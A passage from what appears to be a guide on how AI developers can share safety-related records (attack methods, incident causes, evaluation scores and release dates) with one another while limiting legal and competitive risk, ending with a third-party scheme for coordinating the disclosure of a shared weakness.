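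### Four records, from least to most risky

The order below reflects legal risk to the companies that share the records, not security risk. A leaked attack method can do far more damage than a leaked release date.

| Record | Why it ranks here | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack method | It reveals little about prices or plans, and recipients can use it to protect their users | Send the method to vetted safety staff, under a contract limiting its use |
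| 2. Cause of an incident | It has little effect on competition but may become evidence in a lawsuit | State what failed and how to check for it, and leave out customers and future products |
| 3. Evaluation score | A score for an unreleased model reveals a future product's abilities and its developer's progress | Give scores to an independent evaluator, which tells others only that a model has crossed a danger level |
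| 4. Release date | It is a business plan that rivals could use to time their own prices and releases, and it seldom helps anyone prevent harm | Do not share it with rivals before the public announcement |

The details can change this order. A year-old score for a publicly available model is safer to share than the cause of last week's incident, particularly if the incident involved an unreleased product. An attack method is also more sensitive if it works only on an unannounced feature.

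Dates are the hardest information to share when developers coordinate a repair. Suppose four developers have the same weakness and want to keep it secret until all four have fixed it. They need to know when the last repair will be ready, but if one developer plans to include its repair in a new model, its repair date is also its release date. Each developer could give its date to a trusted third party, which should wait until all four repairs are in place and then tell everyone on the same day that it is safe to publish. If it announced the latest date in advance, the three developers with earlier dates would know that it belonged to the fourth and might guess that it was a release date.
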